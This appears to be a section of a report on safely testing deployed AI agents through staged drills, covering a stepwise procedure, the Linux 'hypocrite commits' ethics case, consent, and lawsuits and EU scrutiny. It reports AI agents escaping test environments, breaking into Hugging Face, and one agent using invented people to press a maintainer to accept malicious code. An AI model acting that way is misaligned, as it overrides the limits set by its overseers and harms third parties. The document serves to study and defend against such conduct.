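The following procedure combines practices from chaos engineering and game days with lessons from the agent studies. Nobody has tested the whole sequence. Each step exposes more of the real organisation than the one before, and a company moves to the next step only when the condition in the last column is met.

| Step | What it can reveal | What could go wrong | Condition for moving on |
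|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discussion exercise | Nobody knows who can stop the agent or restore the data | People describe the official procedure, not what they really do | Someone has checked the answers, and the team has written down a prediction |
| 2. Offline rebuild | Which hazards can turn an agent's error into harm | The rebuild leaves out a detail that matters | The matched control stays harmless |
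| 3. Scripted error in a copy of production | Missing alerts, wrong permissions, slow recovery | The copy has a hidden connection to the live system | Staff can stop the script and undo its effects, and the copy cannot change anything live |
| 4. Live agent in that copy | Routes that nobody thought of | The agent gets out, or contacts someone outside | Enough runs have passed without an attempt to go beyond the task |
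| 5. Scripted error in production, on dummy accounts | Whether the live alerts, caps and backups work | The script slows down a service that real customers share | The cap holds, and no real account has changed |
| 6. Live agent in production, with capped authority | How the agent and staff behave with real work | The agent does harm of a kind the cap does not cover | Losses stay within the prediction before anyone raises the cap |

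The discussion exercise needs only a meeting. The shop's staff might agree that the engineer on call would revoke the refund agent's access, but they haven't tested this until the engineer logs in and revokes a test credential. Offline rebuilds also need few resources, as ROGUE-AI showed.

The script can also check that the copy is isolated by trying to change a file in production and open a public web page. If either attempt succeeds, nobody should start a live agent in the copy. The copy needs fictional customers and an imitation payment service, and outgoing messages should go to a mailbox that only the organisers can read.

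For the live runs, each agent needs its own environment so that it cannot pass on discoveries to the next agent, as OpenAI's agents did. Someone should watch each run and have the authority to stop it without asking a manager. If the shop wants 95% confidence that the agent tries to go beyond its task in no more than 1% of runs, it needs 299 independent runs without an attempt, even a blocked one. The count has to start again after a change of model, because the earlier runs tested a different agent.

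The tests return to a script after using a live agent because the last step depends on a cap that nobody has yet tested in production. Suppose the shop limits the agent to $200 a day. A script tries to pay 15 refunds of $20 to dummy accounts, and the payment system should refuse the eleventh. If it pays all 15, the shop finds out that the cap has failed before a real agent runs under it, and loses no money because it owns the accounts.

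In the last step, the shop should start with errors that it would pay for itself. A duplicate refund costs the shop $20, whereas a duplicate charge takes $20 from a customer who may not be able to spare it. If the agent handles 500 refunds of $20 and wrongly repeats up to 1% of them, the expected loss is at most $100. This estimate assumes real work is no harder than the work in the copy. It also covers only money, so an employee should still approve any message before the agent sends it.

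Many companies should stop before then. Some mistakes have permanent effects, and it is unreasonable to risk one with real customers' medical records, however few records are involved. Much of the benefit comes from the earlier stages. PocketOS could have found the missing undo and the vulnerable backups without using a model, by talking through what its tokens could do and then deleting the database in a test copy through Railway's API. A small company that cannot afford a realistic copy could still do the discussion exercise and practise restoring a backup.

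### The hypocrite commits

In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip a security flaw into the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. They sent its maintainers "hypocrite commits", their name for small changes that appeared to fix a bug but were meant to introduce a worse one. According to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, they sent five patches from two false accounts.

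Wu and Lu's paper says the experiment had a safeguard: when a maintainer approved a flawed patch by email, the researchers would point out the flaw and ask the maintainer not to use it. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that a later review found none of the flawed code in the main version of the kernel. No user was harmed, but nobody had asked the maintainers before taking up their time with fake repairs.

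Wu and Lu did not apply to the university's ethics board until after they had sent the patches because, they said, they were studying how the project handled patches and not the people who handled them. The board then decided that the study was not research on human subjects. Corbet (2021), in *An IEEE statement on the UMN paper*, notes that reviewers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, gave the paper scores that put it in the top 5% of submissions. Other researchers then objected, and the conference's programme committee announced that Wu and Lu had withdrawn the paper (IEEE S&P, 2021). The conference set up an ethical review board for the following year.

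In April 2021 the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned the university from contributing to the kernel. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*, the immediate cause was a different project, whose patches had annoyed him. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board soon said that these recent patches appeared to have been submitted in good faith, but kernel developers still went back through the university's earlier contributions to look for deliberate flaws. The earlier project's five patches thus created far more work than reading them required, and threw suspicion on colleagues who had done nothing wrong.

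The researchers apologised in an open letter, which Phoronix's *University of Minnesota Linux "Hypocrite Commit" Researchers Publish Open Letter* reported. They defended their intentions and said they had not asked for permission because the maintainers would then have looked out for flawed patches. In its statement of 9 May, the University of Minnesota team called the project "inappropriately designed".

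The defence is partly right, because people do read patches more carefully if they know that some are fake, just as staff may check refunds more carefully in the week of a drill. But Wu and Lu could have asked a few senior maintainers, rather than the reviewers, to agree to the experiment, keep the details secret and remove any flawed patch that got through. They could also have announced that tests would take place at some point in the next year, which would have made reviewers only slightly more alert on any given day.

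The ethics board's decision may have been correct under its own definition, but it did not settle whether the experiment was acceptable. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski et al., 2026) links the community's objections to the lack of prior consent. Patch review consists largely of people's work, as does a company's process for correcting refunds. A lawyer's approval of a drill therefore does not replace the agreement of the people who will spend time on it.

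Wu and Lu's deception closely resembles an incident in July 2026, when an agent in AISI's tests also used invented people to press a maintainer to accept malicious code. Unlike Wu and Lu, AISI had not planned the deception, but neither maintainer had agreed to be part of a test.

### Who has to agree

Employees can agree to a drill in general without knowing its date or content, and Amazon and Google both gave staff this kind of general warning months ahead. But employees cannot easily refuse an employer, so their agreement alone gives them little protection. The company should also promise not to use the results against individuals, and it should let people leave the drill for personal reasons without explaining them. In Germany and some other countries, employee representatives may have a legal say if the company records how quickly each person responds.

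The person who approves a drill should not be the one who wants its results. At the shop, the engineer who built the refund agent could propose a live test, but a manager responsible for customers should decide whether to run it. That manager also needs to know when the drill is running, so that someone outside the test team can tell a staged problem from a real one.

**Customers.** Most drills can use actors and dummy accounts instead of real customers. If the shop wants real customers for the last step, it can invite volunteers, explain what might go wrong and promise to correct any error within a stated time. A line in the terms of service is a much weaker form of consent, since few people read it and those who do can only accept it or shop elsewhere.

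A customer also cannot consent to a staged error on behalf of other people. In *Agents of Chaos*, an owner could give an agent access to a mailbox, but the emails also contained other people's information.

**Suppliers.** A duplicate payment in a drill may look like fraud to a payment company, which could freeze the shop's account. A deletion may leave a hosting company's staff trying to rescue data that nobody needs. The shop should have written permission for the planned actions and a contact at the supplier who can confirm that a test is in progress. For a live agent, the permission has to cover anything the agent can do to the supplier's systems, and the supplier may reasonably refuse to grant that.

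No agreement covers people the organisers have not thought of, such as the owner of a website that the agent happens to visit. These people are protected only if the agent cannot reach them. This is the main reason to keep live agents off the public internet until the last step, and to let them contact only approved services even then.

### Legal exposure

Permission also matters legally. In September 2026 a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI over the intrusion at Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit relies on two California laws. One prohibits knowingly accessing a computer system without permission, or causing such access. The other, which is newer, prevents defendants from escaping responsibility by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. It applies to anyone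 who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it could cover a shop as well as an AI company.

LASST still has to prove its case. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, points out that OpenAI told the models to hack but not to break into another company, so OpenAI can argue that it did not knowingly cause the intrusion. The complaint cites evidence that OpenAI had seen its agents misbehave before the attack and carried on. LASST also has to show that it was injured. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing people about the incident, which a court may or may not accept as an injury. LASST is asking for court orders, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

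On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a separate case. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing a dangerous product without enough safeguards or monitoring, and that Bonta called the attack "one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has this problem and that the state had singled OpenAI out. Neither this case nor LASST's depends on whether the agents followed instructions. If the state wins, a company could be liable for how it ran a test even if it never intended the harm.

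In Europe the dispute is about whether the law covers tests. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to deal with the risk of large-scale harm, including loss of control and cyberattacks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, and in October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office considered these insufficient.

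Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Summarising the report in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that the proceedings could open in December or slip to January, and that a company that broke the rules could pay up to 3% of its yearly sales. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies, and has not found that either of them broke the law.

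The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it therefore does not apply to these tests, and that an agent's escape hardly amounts to putting it into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both arguments, along with the Commission's comparison of an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. Bloomberg's sources suggest instead treating the incidents as failures to assess risks during internal research.

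Scannell's reading fits the wording better, at least for OpenAI, which never intended to release the main model it used in these tests. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system's intended purpose, and an escape is not a planned trial. The Commission's argument is strongest on the Act's purpose, because an exemption that still applied after agents had broken into a company with European customers would shield the most dangerous tests from rules that cover much safer products. Until a court decides, a developer cannot safely assume that calling something a test exempts it from the Act.

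Most companies that use agents do not develop models, so they will never need the research exemption, but they still face more ordinary legal risks. A realistic copy of production may contain customers' personal data, which privacy law also protects in tests, so fictional customer data is safer. An agent that gets into a supplier's system may breach a contract as well as an anti-hacking law. Written permission helps with both, but only for the systems and actions it names.

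A company should keep the full record of a drill, whatever the result. LASST's complaint takes much of its account from the technical report that OpenAI published, which may make companies wary of writing things down. A plan that names a risk could help a claimant show that the company foresaw the harm, but it could also show that the company took precautions. Without a plan, the company would struggle to prove that it had set any limits. It should involve a lawyer before the drill, while there is still time to change the design.
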